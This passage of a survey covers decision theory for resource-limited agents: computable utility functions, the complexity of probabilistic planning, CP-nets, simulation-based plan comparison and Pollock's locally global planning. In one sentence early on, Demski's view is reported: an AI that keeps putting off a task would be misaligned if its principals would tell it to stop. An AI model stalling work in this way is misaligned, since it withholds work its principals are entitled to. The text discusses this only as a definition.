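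She also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions. Researchers do not yet fully understand rational agents with computable ones, and she would rather study that case first than generalise for its own sake. She also worries that discontinuous utilities may leave an agent with no best policy. Suppose pressing on day n is worth 10 − 1/n and never pressing is still worth −10. Whatever day the agent picks, the next day is better, but an agent that keeps putting it off forever gets −10, the worst result.

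In response to this worry, Demski wants to allow every preference an agent could have without being open to exploitation, so that he doesn't rule out preferences people really have. Where there is no best policy, he would look for a limit on how much the agent loses. Since there is no foolproof way to tell whether an agent will procrastinate forever, he would leave that judgement to people. He would call an AI that keeps putting off a task misaligned if the people it works for, on seeing this, would tell it to stop delaying. He hopes to get useful guarantees this way, but admits that this is so far only an intuition.

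In a later comment on the post, Demski says he combined separate points to sharpen the contrast. One can assign utilities to propositions and still require the underlying function on worlds to be computable. He claims that an uncomputable function seems less strange if one starts from expectations about propositions.

The dispute is only about futures with no fixed end. If the button will stop working after 1,000 days, a program can read 1,000 digits and print the answer. Kosoy's doubt is therefore reasonable for an agent with a known deadline. It is less convincing for someone who cares whether a species ever dies out, unless they care less about extinctions that happen later.

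### Getting a utility function from preferences

Kosoy's preferred starting point raises the question of when a computable utility function can represent an agent's preferences. Richter and Wong (1996), in *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*, answer it for a consumer choosing between bundles of goods. (A journal article, *Computable preference and utility*, followed in 1999.) They require the quantities of goods to be computable numbers, and they call a strict preference computable if some program can take any two bundles and output yes exactly when the first is strictly better. If the first is not strictly better, the program may run forever. The preference between plans A and B in the first example is computable in this sense, although nobody has a general way to tell when they tie.

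Richter and Wong prove that a strict preference is computable if and only if a computable utility function represents it. The usual construction requires knowing when two bundles are equally good, which a program generally cannot determine, so they use only strict preferences. They first list a set of reference bundles, no two equally good, and assign them the fractions between 0 and 1 in order of preference. To find the utility of a new bundle, the program compares it with more and more reference bundles. Each reference bundle it confirms is better than the new one gives an upper bound, and each it confirms is worse gives a lower bound. The program stops when the bounds are close enough together. Richter and Wong do not have to assume that preferences are continuous, because computability implies continuity here too.

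A consumer's utility function can be computable even when no bundle with computable quantities is the best the consumer can afford. Richter and Wong show that this cannot happen if mixing two bundles never gives something worse than the worse of the two, a standard assumption in economics.

Their utilities represent only the order of the bundles. Lopez-Wild extends the result to gambles and expected utility. He imagines an economist who wants to predict someone's choices. When there are infinitely many outcomes, such as incomes on a continuous scale, the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem guarantees that a suitable utility function exists but does not in general give the economist a way to find it.

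Lopez-Wild's theorem requires the outcomes to form a space with a list of simple points that come as close as one likes to every outcome, and a program must be able to compute the distance between any two of these points. The agent's preferences over all gambles must be complete, transitive and continuous and must satisfy independence, and no gamble may be infinitely better or worse than another. A simple gamble has finitely many of the simple points as outcomes, with fractions as their probabilities. For each simple gamble, one program must be able to list, region by region, all the gambles strictly better than it, and another program all those strictly worse.

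If all this holds, the agent's preferences rank options by the expected value of a computable utility function, and an algorithm can compute this function from the preferences. The function is unique in the same sense as in the original theorem.

The traveller finds Bangkok exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. The algorithm cannot confirm this tie, but it can confirm that Bangkok is better than a gamble with a 0.74 chance of Cardiff and worse than one with a 0.76 chance. By narrowing this interval, it can approximate Bangkok's utility as closely as anyone likes, though it can never establish that the utility is exactly 3/4.

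Richter and Wong's result holds in both directions, but Lopez-Wild proves only part of the converse of his. He shows that a computable utility function always gives preferences of the required kind if the space of outcomes is computably compact, which means roughly that, from any suitable list of regions, a program can pick finitely many that cover the space. Whether this holds more generally is open. His theorem takes the probabilities in the gambles as given. In *Computable Qualitative Probability*, he studies how to compute probabilities from an agent's judgements about which events are more likely.

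None of these theorems shows that a rational agent's preferences have to be computable. The button preference satisfies all four conditions of the original von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, since an agent with this preference ranks gambles by the expected value of a function that is 10 if the agent ever presses the button and −10 otherwise. The preference fails Lopez-Wild's conditions because it is not continuous over histories. Ruling it out as irrational would require a reason to add computability or continuity over histories to the original four conditions.

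## How hard is it to tell which of two plans is better?

When the future has a fixed end and every outcome has a computable utility, a program can calculate a plan's expected utility, but the calculation may take longer than anyone can wait. How fast the work grows depends on whether an agent wants to evaluate one plan, compare two plans it already has, or find the best of all the plans it could adopt. For plans with uncertain results, comparing two plans is no harder than evaluating one, but finding the best is generally harder. For preferences of the form "other things equal, X is better than Y", finding the best option can be easy even when comparing two lesser ones is hard.

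### Plans for a sand castle

Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, use the example of someone on a beach who wants a sand castle. She can dig a moat, which succeeds with probability 1/2, or try to build the castle. Building succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there is none. If building fails, it destroys any existing moat with probability 1/2.

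Suppose she has time for three actions and is choosing between "dig, dig, build" and "dig, build, build". After two digs there is a moat with probability 3/4, so the first plan succeeds with probability

$$\tfrac34 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 \times \tfrac14 = 0.4375.$$

Under the second plan, she has a moat with probability 1/2 when she first tries to build, so that attempt succeeds with probability 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.375. The probability that she starts the second attempt with a moat but no castle is 1/8, because the dig must work, the first attempt must fail and the moat must survive. The probability that she starts it with neither is 1/2. The second attempt therefore adds 1/8 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.1875, for a total of 0.5625, so "dig, build, build" is better.

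Skipping the moat and building three times is better than either plan, and is the best of the eight sequences of three actions. She then succeeds with probability 1 − (3/4)³, or about 0.578.

The calculation tracks the probability of each state after each action. The two yes-or-no features here, the moat and the castle, give only four states. Each additional feature doubles the number of states, and each additional step doubles the number of sequences.

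### Complexity classes

Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no questions by how much time or memory a program needs as the description of the question gets longer. Six of their classes matter here:

- *P*: a program can answer in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length, such as its square.
- *NP*: whenever the answer is yes, there is a short proof that a program can check quickly. An example is whether one can set the variables of a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula comes out true. A setting that works is the proof, but with 50 variables there are about 10^15 settings to search.
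- *PP*: questions about majorities, such as whether more than half of those settings make the formula true. A single setting proves nothing here.
- *NP^PP*: questions that a program could answer by guessing a solution and then asking a PP question to check it. An example is whether one can set the first ten variables so that most settings of the others make the formula true.
- *PSPACE*: a program can answer with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length, however long it takes.
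- *EXP*: a program can answer in a time that may grow exponentially.

Each class contains the ones before it. P is provably smaller than EXP. Nobody has proved that the classes in between are larger than P, although most researchers think they are. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class.

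Littman and colleagues study two questions: whether a given plan succeeds with more than a given probability, and whether any plan up to a given size does. The answers depend on how one describes the world. One can list every state, or one can list the features and specify how each action changes them, which may be exponentially shorter. Each problem in the table is complete for the class shown. (PL is a class inside P.)

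| Kind of plan | Evaluate, states listed | Find, states listed | Evaluate, features only | Find, features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence of actions | PL | NP | PP | NP^PP |
| Conditional, without loops | PL | NP | PP | NP^PP |
| Conditional, with loops | PL | NP | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| No limit on size | – | P | – | EXP |

Evaluating a plan is easy when the description lists all the states, because a program can follow the probabilities step by step, as in the sand castle example. If the description lists only the features, the same method has to go through exponentially many states.

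The last row shows that limiting a plan's size can make the best plan harder to find. When the states are listed and the plan can be any size, a program can work backwards from the goal and choose the best action for each state separately. If the size is limited, the program also has to decide which states to treat alike, and there are many ways to group them.

Comparing two plans belongs in the same class as evaluating one, at least for plans without loops. Let *a* and *b* be the probabilities that plans A and B succeed. Imagine a combined plan that starts with a fair coin toss. On heads, the agent carries out A and wins if A succeeds. On tails, it carries out B and wins if B fails. The probability of winning is

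$$\tfrac12 a + \tfrac12(1-b) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(a-b),$$

which is above 1/2 exactly when A is better. Anyone who can check whether one plan succeeds more than half the time can therefore compare any two. Conversely, anyone who can compare two plans can check whether A succeeds with probability above 0.7, say, by comparing it with a plan that succeeds with probability exactly 0.7. So when the description lists only features, comparison is PP-complete too.

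These results are about the hardest cases. The greasy blocks have 300 features, but a person can still compare the two plans by hand. Littman and colleagues also mention early experiments in which random PP problems behaved much like random NP problems, for which programmers have good search heuristics.

### Other things equal

Sometimes the results of each option are certain and the difficulty comes from the preferences. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) starts from the observation that most people will not rank every possible outcome or assign utilities to them. People more often say things like "a round table is better than a square one". They mean that a round table beats a square one of similar height, wood and price, not that any round table beats any square one.

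A *CP-net*, or conditional preference network, records statements of this kind. For each feature, the user names the other features that affect which value she prefers, called its *parents*, and gives her preference for every combination of the parents' values. With 20 yes-or-no features there are about a million outcomes to rank, but if no feature has more than two parents, she gives at most 80 preferences.

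One of their examples is a dinner with three courses to decide:

- Main course: meat is better than fish.
- Soup: fish soup is better if the main course is meat, and vegetable soup is better if it is fish.
- Wine: white is better with fish soup, and red is better with vegetable soup.

Each line compares dinners that differ in one course. Changing a single course to the preferred value, with everything else the same, is an *improving flip*. The net entails that one dinner is better than another exactly when a series of improving flips leads from the worse to the better. (This holds for any *acyclic* net, meaning one in which no feature depends on itself through a chain of parents.) Working through all eight dinners gives this order, from best to worst:

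1. Meat, fish soup, white wine
2. Meat, fish soup, red wine
3. Meat, vegetable soup, red wine
4. Meat, vegetable soup, white wine, *and* fish, vegetable soup, red wine (unranked against each other)
5. Fish, vegetable soup, white wine
6. Fish, fish soup, white wine
7. Fish, fish soup, red wine

Finding the best dinner takes one pass from the top of the net to the bottom. The diner chooses meat, then the soup that goes best with meat, then the wine that goes best with that soup. In any acyclic net this takes time proportional to the number of features.

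The two dinners in fourth place are unranked relative to each other, not tied. The first has the preferred main course, meat, but the wrong soup for it and the wrong wine for that soup. The second has the less preferred main course, fish, and everything else suits it. No series of flips connects them, because the main course can only change from fish to meat, and making that change to the fish dinner leads directly to number 3. The diner may well prefer one of the two, but the net does not contain that information.

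### Searching for a series of flips

To confirm that number 3 is better than number 7, the search starts with fish, fish soup and red wine. It changes the soup to vegetable, which is an improvement with fish, and then changes the main course to meat. If the main course changes first, the search cannot reach number 3, because with meat, both switching to vegetable soup and going back to fish make the meal worse.

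In this net a program can avoid dead ends by changing the lowest courses first, but that stops working when a feature has several parents. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of an evening outfit in which black is better than white for both jacket and trousers. A red shirt is better if the jacket and trousers match, and a white one if they don't. To get from a white jacket, white trousers and a red shirt to a black jacket, white trousers and a white shirt, a program has to change the jacket first. If it starts with the trousers, it cannot change them back to white.

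For acyclic nets with two-valued features, the difficulty of deciding whether one outcome is better than another depends on the shape of the net:

- If no feature has more than one parent, as in the dinner, the time grows with the square of the number of features.
- If there are no loops even when one ignores the direction of the dependences, and the number of parents has a fixed limit, the problem is still in P.
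- If there can be such loops but never more than one directed path between two features, it is NP-complete.
- It is also NP-complete if there can be more paths, as long as their number grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the net.

For acyclic nets in general the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as anything in NP, but Boutilier and colleagues could not say whether it belongs to NP. A series of flips proves that one outcome is better, but with no limit on the number of parents, the shortest series can be exponentially long. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018) still lists membership in NP as an open question. It also shows that three parents per feature are enough to make the problem NP-hard, while the earlier proof needed six.

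Some preferences can only be represented by a net with cycles. For example, a diner may prefer meat if the wine is red and fish if it is white, but also prefer red wine with meat and white wine with fish. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) shows that comparing two outcomes in nets that allow cycles is PSPACE-complete, even if the preferences are consistent. Checking whether the preferences are consistent is also PSPACE-complete. Deciding whether there is an outcome with none better is only NP-complete.

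The proof translates planning problems into preferences. Each action that changes one feature becomes a preference for the new value over the old one whenever the action is possible. A plan that leads from the start to the goal becomes a series of improving flips. So a fast method for comparing two outcomes under such preferences would also be a fast method for finding plans.

For some purposes, a weaker question is enough. A shop that lists products for a customer only has to avoid putting a product above one that the net entails is better. If the net is acyclic, a program can compare two products by looking for a feature where they differ but everything above that feature in the net is the same. The shop can safely list first a product that has the preferred value for such a feature. This test takes time proportional to the number of features, and a program can also use it to sort a whole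 list without contradicting the net. In the dinner example, it puts the meat dinner in fourth place above the fish dinner. The test only guarantees that the list agrees with the net, so a diner who prefers that fish dinner would still find the two in the wrong order.

Passing the test also partly answers the harder question, because if one product can be ranked ahead of the other, the net does not entail that it is worse. *Constrained Optimization with Qualitative Preferences* (2021) gives an algorithm that breaks a comparison into comparisons on smaller nets and can sometimes answer no after a single check.

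### Running both plans on the same days

Computing the exact value of a plan with uncertain results may be infeasible when the description lists only features, but simulating the plan is easy. Littman and colleagues note that a program can generate the next state by going through the features one at a time and tossing a suitably weighted coin for each. Repeating this until the plan ends gives one sample of its payoff, and the average over many runs estimates its expected utility. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, the average of *n* independent runs has a standard error of σ/√n, which is roughly how far the average typically is from the true value.

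Suppose a delivery company is choosing between two routes, and the daily profit on each has a standard deviation of 10 dollars. If it simulates the two routes on different days, the difference in profit between one run of each has a variance of 100 + 100 = 200. To estimate the average difference with a standard error of 0.5 dollars, it needs 200/0.5² = 800 runs of each route.

It needs far fewer if it runs both routes on the same simulated days, with the same traffic, weather and customers. Simulation researchers call this method *common random numbers*. Most of the variation comes from good and bad days that affect both routes, and it disappears when one subtracts one profit from the other. If the profits have a correlation of 0.95, the variance of the difference is

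$$100 + 100 - 2 \times 0.95 \times 10 \times 10 = 10,$$

and a standard error of 0.5 takes only 10/0.5² = 40 paired runs. The average difference is the same as before, because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages whether or not the runs are correlated.

Pairing makes the comparison less precise if the same events help one plan and hurt the other. For someone deciding between selling ice cream and selling umbrellas, sunny days would raise ice cream sales and lower umbrella sales. With a correlation of −0.95, the variance would be 390, and the same precision would take 1,560 pairs.

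### Getting the order before the values

After 40 paired runs, the company has only a rough estimate of the profit from each route. Each average has a standard error of 10/√40, or about 1.6 dollars, so if the averages are 103 and 101, either could easily be off by 3 dollars. But the difference of 2 dollars is four times its standard error, so the company can be almost certain which route is better.

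The order often becomes clear early even without pairing. Suppose the true difference is 2 dollars and the runs are independent. The chance that the worse route has the higher average falls much faster than the standard error:

| Runs of each route | Standard error of the difference | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 dollars | 16% |
| 200 | 1 dollar | 2.3% |
| 800 | 0.5 dollars | 0.003% |

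*Ordinal optimisation* is a family of methods that use this fact. They try to rank plans correctly rather than measure each one accurately, and they settle for a good plan instead of the best. If a planner picks 59 plans at random from any large set, there is a 95% chance that at least one is in the top 5%, because the chance that all 59 miss it is 0.95^59, or about 0.05. This holds whether the set contains a thousand plans or 10^100. The planner still has to work out which of the 59 is the good one, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high. A place in the top 5% also means little if one plan is vastly better than all the rest.

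*Ranking and selection* methods calculate how many runs are needed to guarantee that the chance of error stays within a chosen limit. The user sets that limit and a difference too small to care about. Suppose the company doesn't care about differences below 1 dollar and accepts a 5% chance of choosing the worse route when the difference is larger. It then needs 542 independent runs of each route, or 28 paired runs.

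### What the guarantees assume

These figures for the two routes assume that the runs are independent of one another, that the company knows the variance, and that averages follow the normal distribution closely. A guarantee that needs neither the variance nor the normal distribution is available when payoffs have known limits. For plans that either succeed or fail, let *d* be the true difference between their probabilities of success. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the worse plan does at least as well over *n* runs of each is at most

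$$e^{-nd^2/2}.$$

"Dig, build, build" is better than "dig, dig, build" by 0.125, so 590 runs of each are enough to bring the chance of error below 1%. Building three times is better than "dig, build, build" by only about 0.016, so the same guarantee takes about 38,000 runs of each.

The number of states does not appear in this formula, so an agent can compare two plans by simulation even in a world with 300 features, provided the difference between the plans is not tiny. In the hardest PP problems, it is tiny. For example, a formula with 50 variables may be true in exactly half of its settings or in one more than half, and the two plans that correspond to these cases differ in probability of success by about 10^−15. Telling them apart with the same guarantee would take about 10^31 runs. But if the payoff is either success or failure, an agent that picks the wrong plan loses almost nothing.

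Simulation helps less with finding a good plan than with comparing two. Littman and colleagues show that finding the best plan is NP-hard even with listed states, using formulas made of clauses that must all hold. A plan sets the variables, the world picks one clause at random, and the plan succeeds if its settings satisfy that clause. With 100 clauses, a plan that satisfies all of them always succeeds, and any other fails at least 1% of the time. Finding a plan that always succeeds is the hard part, since an agent already given one plan of each kind would need only 459 runs to have a 99% chance of seeing the worse one fail.

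Rare disasters can make it hard to compare even two plans. Suppose a plan has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a million dollars. This lowers its expected value by 100 dollars, but there is a 90% chance that 1,000 runs will include no disasters. The sample then looks steady, and the calculated standard error is far too small. Hoeffding's inequality still holds, but it requires an enormous number of runs because the possible loss is so large.

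These guarantees also cover only which plan is better in the simulator. If the simulator underestimates traffic on one route, more runs will make the company more confident in the wrong answer.

### Comparing plans without probabilities

Often nobody knows the probabilities a simulator would need. Shmaryahu, Hoffmann and Shani (2019), in *Comparative Criteria for Partially Observable Contingent Planning*, study plans that branch on what the agent observes, when the agent knows what could happen but not how likely it is. They point out that researchers often report a plan's average number of steps as if all cases were equally likely, which is untrue in many applications.

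The safest way to compare two plans is to check whether one does better than the other from every possible starting state. If so, it is better whatever the probabilities of those states. Usually each plan is better in some states, so the agent has to use a weaker test. It can compare the plans' worst cases, which makes sense for a cave diver who must have enough air to get back whatever happens. It can compare their best cases if it has reason to think things will probably go well. It can also ignore branches with more than a certain number of mishaps, such as those where more than two corridors are blocked at once.

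In one example, an agent has to get through one of three doors, two of which may be locked. One plan is better than another in the best case but worse in the worst case. Which plan has the lower expected cost depends on how likely the doors are to be locked, so choosing by the best or worst case alone amounts to guessing those probabilities. Ignoring mishaps also involves a guess, because it is safe only if the ignored branches are both unlikely and not too costly.

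### Goals as approximations

Most planning programs use neither probabilities nor utilities. They take a goal, such as having bananas, and look for a plan that achieves it. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, argue that a planner's preferences over outcomes are fundamental, and that goals are a computationally useful approximation to them.

They define a goal as something that is at least as good to have as not to have, all else being equal. CP-nets use the same kind of comparison. Even if bananas are a goal, some outcomes with bananas can be worse than some without them. A monkey that gets bananas could still be worse off than if it had stayed where it was, because the climb was exhausting or it slipped on a peel along the way.

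When the results of plans are certain, plan A is at least as good as plan B if it achieves every goal that B achieves and the two are alike in every respect that the goals do not cover. This is the only safe comparison that goals support, and it leaves most pairs unranked. If two outcomes each satisfy a random subset of ten goals, the first has a 3/4 chance of doing at least as well as the second on any single goal, and so about a 6% chance of doing so on all ten. Counting both directions, goals rank about 11% of such pairs, even if the outcomes are alike in every other respect.

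Whether something counts as a goal can also depend on how one describes the outcomes. Wearing a raincoat is better than not wearing one when it rains but worse when it is sunny, so it is not a goal in general. It becomes a goal if the description only allows comparisons between rainy outcomes. Wellman and Doyle suggest looking for a more basic goal, such as staying dry.

Planners often split a goal into parts, and this can go wrong too. A family may have the goal of selling its house and buying another, but selling the house is not a goal by itself, because selling without buying would leave the family homeless.

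Goals greatly reduce the computation needed for planning. They fix some features of the outcome, so the planner has fewer to weigh up, and they give the search a direction. They also make it easy to tell when to stop, because a program can check whether a plan achieves its goal without looking at any other plan, whereas showing that a plan maximises expected utility requires ruling out every alternative. But stopping at the first plan that achieves the goal gives no upper bound on how much better another plan might have been. Finding such a bound requires information that the goal leaves out, such as the most that any outcome could be worth.

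## Can plans be compared one at a time?

The delivery company could compare its two simulated routes in isolation because nothing else it did depended on which one it took. Most agents have other plans, which a new plan can help or hinder. John Pollock, who devised the greasy blocks problem, argues that such an agent cannot choose between two limited plans by comparing their expected utilities, which he calls "expected values".

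### Two offices and a battery

In one of Pollock's examples, an office robot has to copy a document and deliver the copy to either of two offices. He gives no numbers, but suppose a delivered copy is worth 15, the trip to office 1 subtracts 5 from that value, and the trip to office 2 subtracts 6. Delivering to office 1 is then worth 10, and delivering to office 2 is worth 9.

The robot could go to both offices, but the second copy would be worth nothing, so the two trips together would be worth only 15 − 11 = 4. Pollock says that two plans *compete weakly* when merging them gives a plan with a lower expected value than at least one of them. He considers the natural rule that an agent should adopt a plan if and only if no competitor has a higher expected value. If the two deliveries are the only plans, the rule selects the delivery to office 1.

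Now suppose that recharging the battery is worth 3. Delivering to office 2 and then recharging is worth 12, and this plan still competes with delivering to office 1, because doing everything in both plans would be worth only 7. The order has reversed, 12 to 10. If the robot adds recharging to the office 1 plan as well, the order returns, 13 to 12. It can reverse again if there is some mail to collect, worth 2:

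| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Office 1 | 10 |
| Office 2, recharge | 12 |
| Office 1, recharge | 13 |
| Office 2, recharge, collect mail | 14 |
| Office 1, recharge, collect mail | 15 |

Each plan in the table has a better competitor in the next row, and the last row will have one too if the robot can find another errand worth more than 1. If it can always find another such errand, the rule forbids every plan. Pollock finds this absurd, since the robot obviously should deliver the document.

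The argument works only if the extra errands are worth more than the original difference in value. If delivering to office 2 were worth only 1, the extra errands would have to be worth more than 9. Pollock thinks an agent with many goals can almost always find such errands.

Pollock uses the example of a truck that has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver to answer a possible objection, that recharging has nothing to do with the delivery and the robot should not combine unrelated errands into one plan. Suppose each load is worth 10 on arrival, each trip costs 2, and carrying both loads at once risks damaging the springs, at an expected cost of 5. One trip with both loads is worth 20 − 2 − 5 = 13, and a trip with only the gold or only the silver is worth 8, so carrying both is the best of these three plans. But making two trips is worth 16, and the driver can find that out only by combining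 two plans with unrelated goals.

Weak competition does not sort plans into sets of alternatives either. Someone preparing for a wedding wants one borrowed thing and one blue thing. A borrowed blue scarf competes with a borrowed necklace and also with a blue ribbon. The necklace and the ribbon do not compete, so the scarf's competitors include two things the person might well choose together.

### Why not compare complete policies?

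A complete policy already covers everything the agent will ever do, so nobody can add an errand to it. Any two complete policies differ in at least one situation, so the agent cannot follow both. If the robot only ever had to deal with the deliveries and the battery, it could list its complete policies and choose the best, which is to deliver to office 1 and recharge.

Pollock rules out complete policies mainly because they would be far too large for a real agent to construct. *Locally Global Planning* (Pollock 2000) adds that their values may not be well defined. Calculating a policy's value requires a cutoff date, and Pollock sees no non-arbitrary way to choose one. There is always some chance that the agent will still be active after that date, and large enough gains or losses then could determine which policy is better.

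How serious this is depends on how fast the stakes grow. Suppose the agent has a 99% chance of surviving each year, and no year can add or subtract more than 100. The years after the first thousand then change a policy's expected value by less than 0.5 in total, so ignoring them is fairly safe. But if the limit of 100 rose by 2% a year, each year could change the expected value by more than the year before, so no cutoff date would be safe.

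A planner could instead solve one small problem completely and leave the rest for later. Pollock objects that the best policy for the small problem may not be part of the best policy for a larger one. Suppose a charger next to office 2 makes recharging worth 5 after a delivery there, while recharging is still worth 3 after a delivery to office 1. Delivering to office 2 and recharging is then worth 14, while delivering to office 1 and recharging is worth 13. A robot that considered only the deliveries would choose office 1, even if it calculated their values correctly.

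### The master plan

Pollock's alternative is *locally global planning*. The agent still makes small plans, but it judges them by their effect on everything else it intends to do:

1. The agent merges all the plans that it has adopted and not yet carried out into a *master plan*. With 30 plans of ten instructions each, the master plan has 300 instructions. It stays small because it covers only the situations that those plans mention.
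2. When the agent thinks of a possible change, it estimates how much the change would raise or lower the expected value of the master plan.
3. If the change would raise it, the agent makes the change.
4. The agent keeps looking for further changes for as long as it operates.

If M is the master plan, C is a change and M∆C is the master plan after the change, the *marginal expected value* of the change is

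$$MEV(C, M) = EV(M \Delta C) - EV(M).$$

A change can remove plans as well as add them. If the robot has already adopted the trip to office 2, adding a trip to office 1 lowers the value of its master plan from 9 to 4, but replacing the trip to office 2 with the trip to office 1 raises it to 10. Some improvements require replacing one plan with several. If the driver already plans to carry both loads together, replacing that plan with a trip for the gold alone lowers the value from 13 to 8, but replacing it with two separate trips raises the value to 16.

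Marginal values do not prevent the reversal. For a robot with no other plans, delivering to office 1 adds 10, while delivering to office 2 and recharging adds 12. But Pollock's principle does not rule out a plan just because a competitor is better. The robot can reach 13 by adopting the office 1 plan and later adding recharging, or by adopting the other plan and later switching to office 1.

For Pollock, the agent has to act on the best master plan it has found so far. He does not ask it to find the best possible one, because there may be none if the agent can go on improving its plans without limit. Even if there is one, the agent could not know it had found it before finishing all its reasoning about the world, which may never end.

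This resembles *satisficing*, Herbert Simon's term for accepting any option that reaches a set threshold. Unlike a satisficer, though, Pollock's agent would switch plans if it thought of a better one. With a threshold of 8, a satisficer who had adopted the trip to office 2 would keep that plan even after thinking of office 1.

Calculating the value of a whole master plan could be a huge task. Pollock imagines an agent with 1,000 plans of ten steps each, or 10,000 steps in all, at a time when one of the leading planning programs could find plans of 105 steps. He therefore lets the agent assume that the values of separate plans can be added together, unless it finds a reason to think otherwise. The agent can then estimate a new plan's value separately and check whether the plan conflicts with those it already has. It may be able to resolve a conflict by reordering the steps or adding another.

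The method depends on finding the conflicts. Checking a new plan against 1,000 others one at a time takes 1,000 checks. But the new plan may conflict only with a combination of two others, for example if the battery can power any two of the three plans but not all three. Checking every pair of existing plans for such conflicts takes another 499,500 checks. Pollock accepts that it is not yet known whether a program can search for conflicts efficiently, and he offers his account as a theory of what a planner should do, not as a working planner.

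An agent that keeps looking for improvements may also stop finding them. Siddiqui and Haslum (2015), in *Continuing Plan Quality Optimisation*, report that some planning programs improve their plans quickly at first but then stall far from the best possible plan, even after several more hours. The truck example shows one way this can happen. A program that replaces one plan at a time with one other plan will never get from 13 to 16. Pollock's principle allows the larger change, but the program still has to find it.

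### Plans as filters

Pollock's agent will give up an adopted plan for any improvement it finds. Bratman, Israel and Pollack, in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), make adopted plans harder to dislodge, because an agent that keeps reconsidering its plans gains little from having made them. (Martha Pollack is a computer scientist and no relation to the argument about the two offices.)

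In their account, plans reduce the amount of reasoning in two ways. They give reasoning a definite purpose, since someone who has decided to read a particular book today only has to work out how to get it. They also rule out options, so someone who plans to attend a meeting need not consider anything that would make them miss it.

A plan can leave many details open. Someone can decide to buy a book without deciding how to pay. They can also plan to spend all their cash at lunch, because they can buy the book with a credit card. If they had already decided to pay for the book in cash, the two plans would conflict.

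When a new option comes up, the agent first checks whether it is compatible with its existing plans. If so, the agent weighs it against any other compatible options. If not, the agent normally ignores it, but an *override* can make the agent reconsider when the option meets certain conditions, such as offering a large saving.

Bratman and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that repairs computer equipment. It arrives with a new picture tube for a faulty display and finds that someone has turned the contrast down. Turning it up is incompatible with replacing the tube, but is so much cheaper that reconsidering the plan is worthwhile. On another visit, the robot finds a spare tube slightly better than the one it brought, but installs the worse one because it does not stop to compare them. Bratman and colleagues do not consider this a design fault if the comparison would have kept the robot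 from important repairs elsewhere.

No override is right every time. A robot that reconsiders more readily misses fewer improvements but wastes more time on comparisons that turn out not to matter. The filter also has to be quick, so it may let through some incompatible options or block some compatible ones.

Suppose the office robot has adopted the trip to office 2 and then learns that office 1 also needs the document. By Pollock's principle, it should switch, because switching adds 1 in value. With a filter, it may never compare the two trips, which is better if comparing them would lose more than 1 in value. The trip to office 1 still ranks higher, even when the robot does better not to compare them.

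### Small worlds

Leonard Savage, whose axioms derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences, also thought people could fully compare options only within a limited problem. His son recalls in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020) that Savage contrasted two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it." Looking before you leap, taken to the extreme, means choosing a policy for the rest of your life. Savage thought people could not plan even a picnic that way. He applied his theory to *small worlds*, decision problems limited enough for someone to think through every possibility in advance.

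Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, explains why Savage needed this limit. Savage's axioms require a person's choices to be consistent with one another, and he expected people to achieve this by making quick judgments, checking them and revising them. He revised his own judgments this way when Maurice Allais showed him that his choices between lotteries were inconsistent. A person can finish this process before acting in a small world, but in a large one, something may happen whose implications they never explored. They may then reasonably rethink which of two events is more likely, in a way that Savage's rule for updating probabilities does not allow.

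A small world has to leave things out, but its ranking of options is still correct if everything left out is worth the same whichever option the agent chooses. For example, if recharging is worth 3 after either delivery, office 1 is better whether or not the small world includes the battery. But if the charger next to office 2 raises that value to 5 after a delivery there, leaving out the battery gives the wrong answer.

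The reversal comes from mixing two small worlds. The plan worth 10 was evaluated on deliveries only, and the plan worth 12 on deliveries and the battery. Evaluating both plans in the same small world avoids this, but the agent still has to judge what it can safely leave out. It may not need exact values for that, since an omission can reverse the order only if it favours office 2 by more than 1.

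### Choosing among the options in view

The philosopher Paul Weirich replies that agents can still optimise if they consider only salient options, those that stand out to them. He argues that this has the advantages of locally global planning without some of its drawbacks. He recommends that decision theory adopt some of Pollock's ideas about settling for improvements when an agent cannot realistically optimise among all options, though he does not endorse Pollock's theory.

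Suppose the robot has thought of delivering to either office, with or without recharging. The best of these four plans is to deliver to office 1 and recharge, worth 13. A plan that includes collecting the mail may be better, but the robot has not thought of it, so it does not prevent the robot from choosing.

Requiring the agent to choose the best option it has thought of avoids a weakness in Pollock's principle as he states it. If the master plan is empty, delivering to office 2 is an improvement, so the principle permits the robot to adopt that plan even if it has also thought of the better plan of delivering to office 1. The robot may then set off for office 2 before it switches. Pollock says elsewhere that the better of two additions is the one that adds more, but his principle does not require the agent to choose it.

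The result still depends on which options the agent considers. If the robot considers only two plans, delivering to office 1 or delivering to office 2 and recharging, it will choose the plan worth 12 and miss the one worth 13. Pollock's agent might find the better plan later by switching offices. On either approach, the agent needs a good way to generate options, which expected value does not provide.

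Adam Morton, in his review of *Thinking about Acting*, Pollock's book-length account of his theory, worries instead that an agent may have more to work out if it takes its own limits into account than if it ignores them. To choose a paperback at an airport, the agent would apparently have to treat each book as part of a plan and compare those plans within an outline of much of its life. Morton concedes that Pollock argues at each stage that the work is manageable and doesn't ask the agent to optimise its overall life plan. The agent keeps that plan as long as its results are good enough. Morton describes this as careful optimising with something like satisficing around it.

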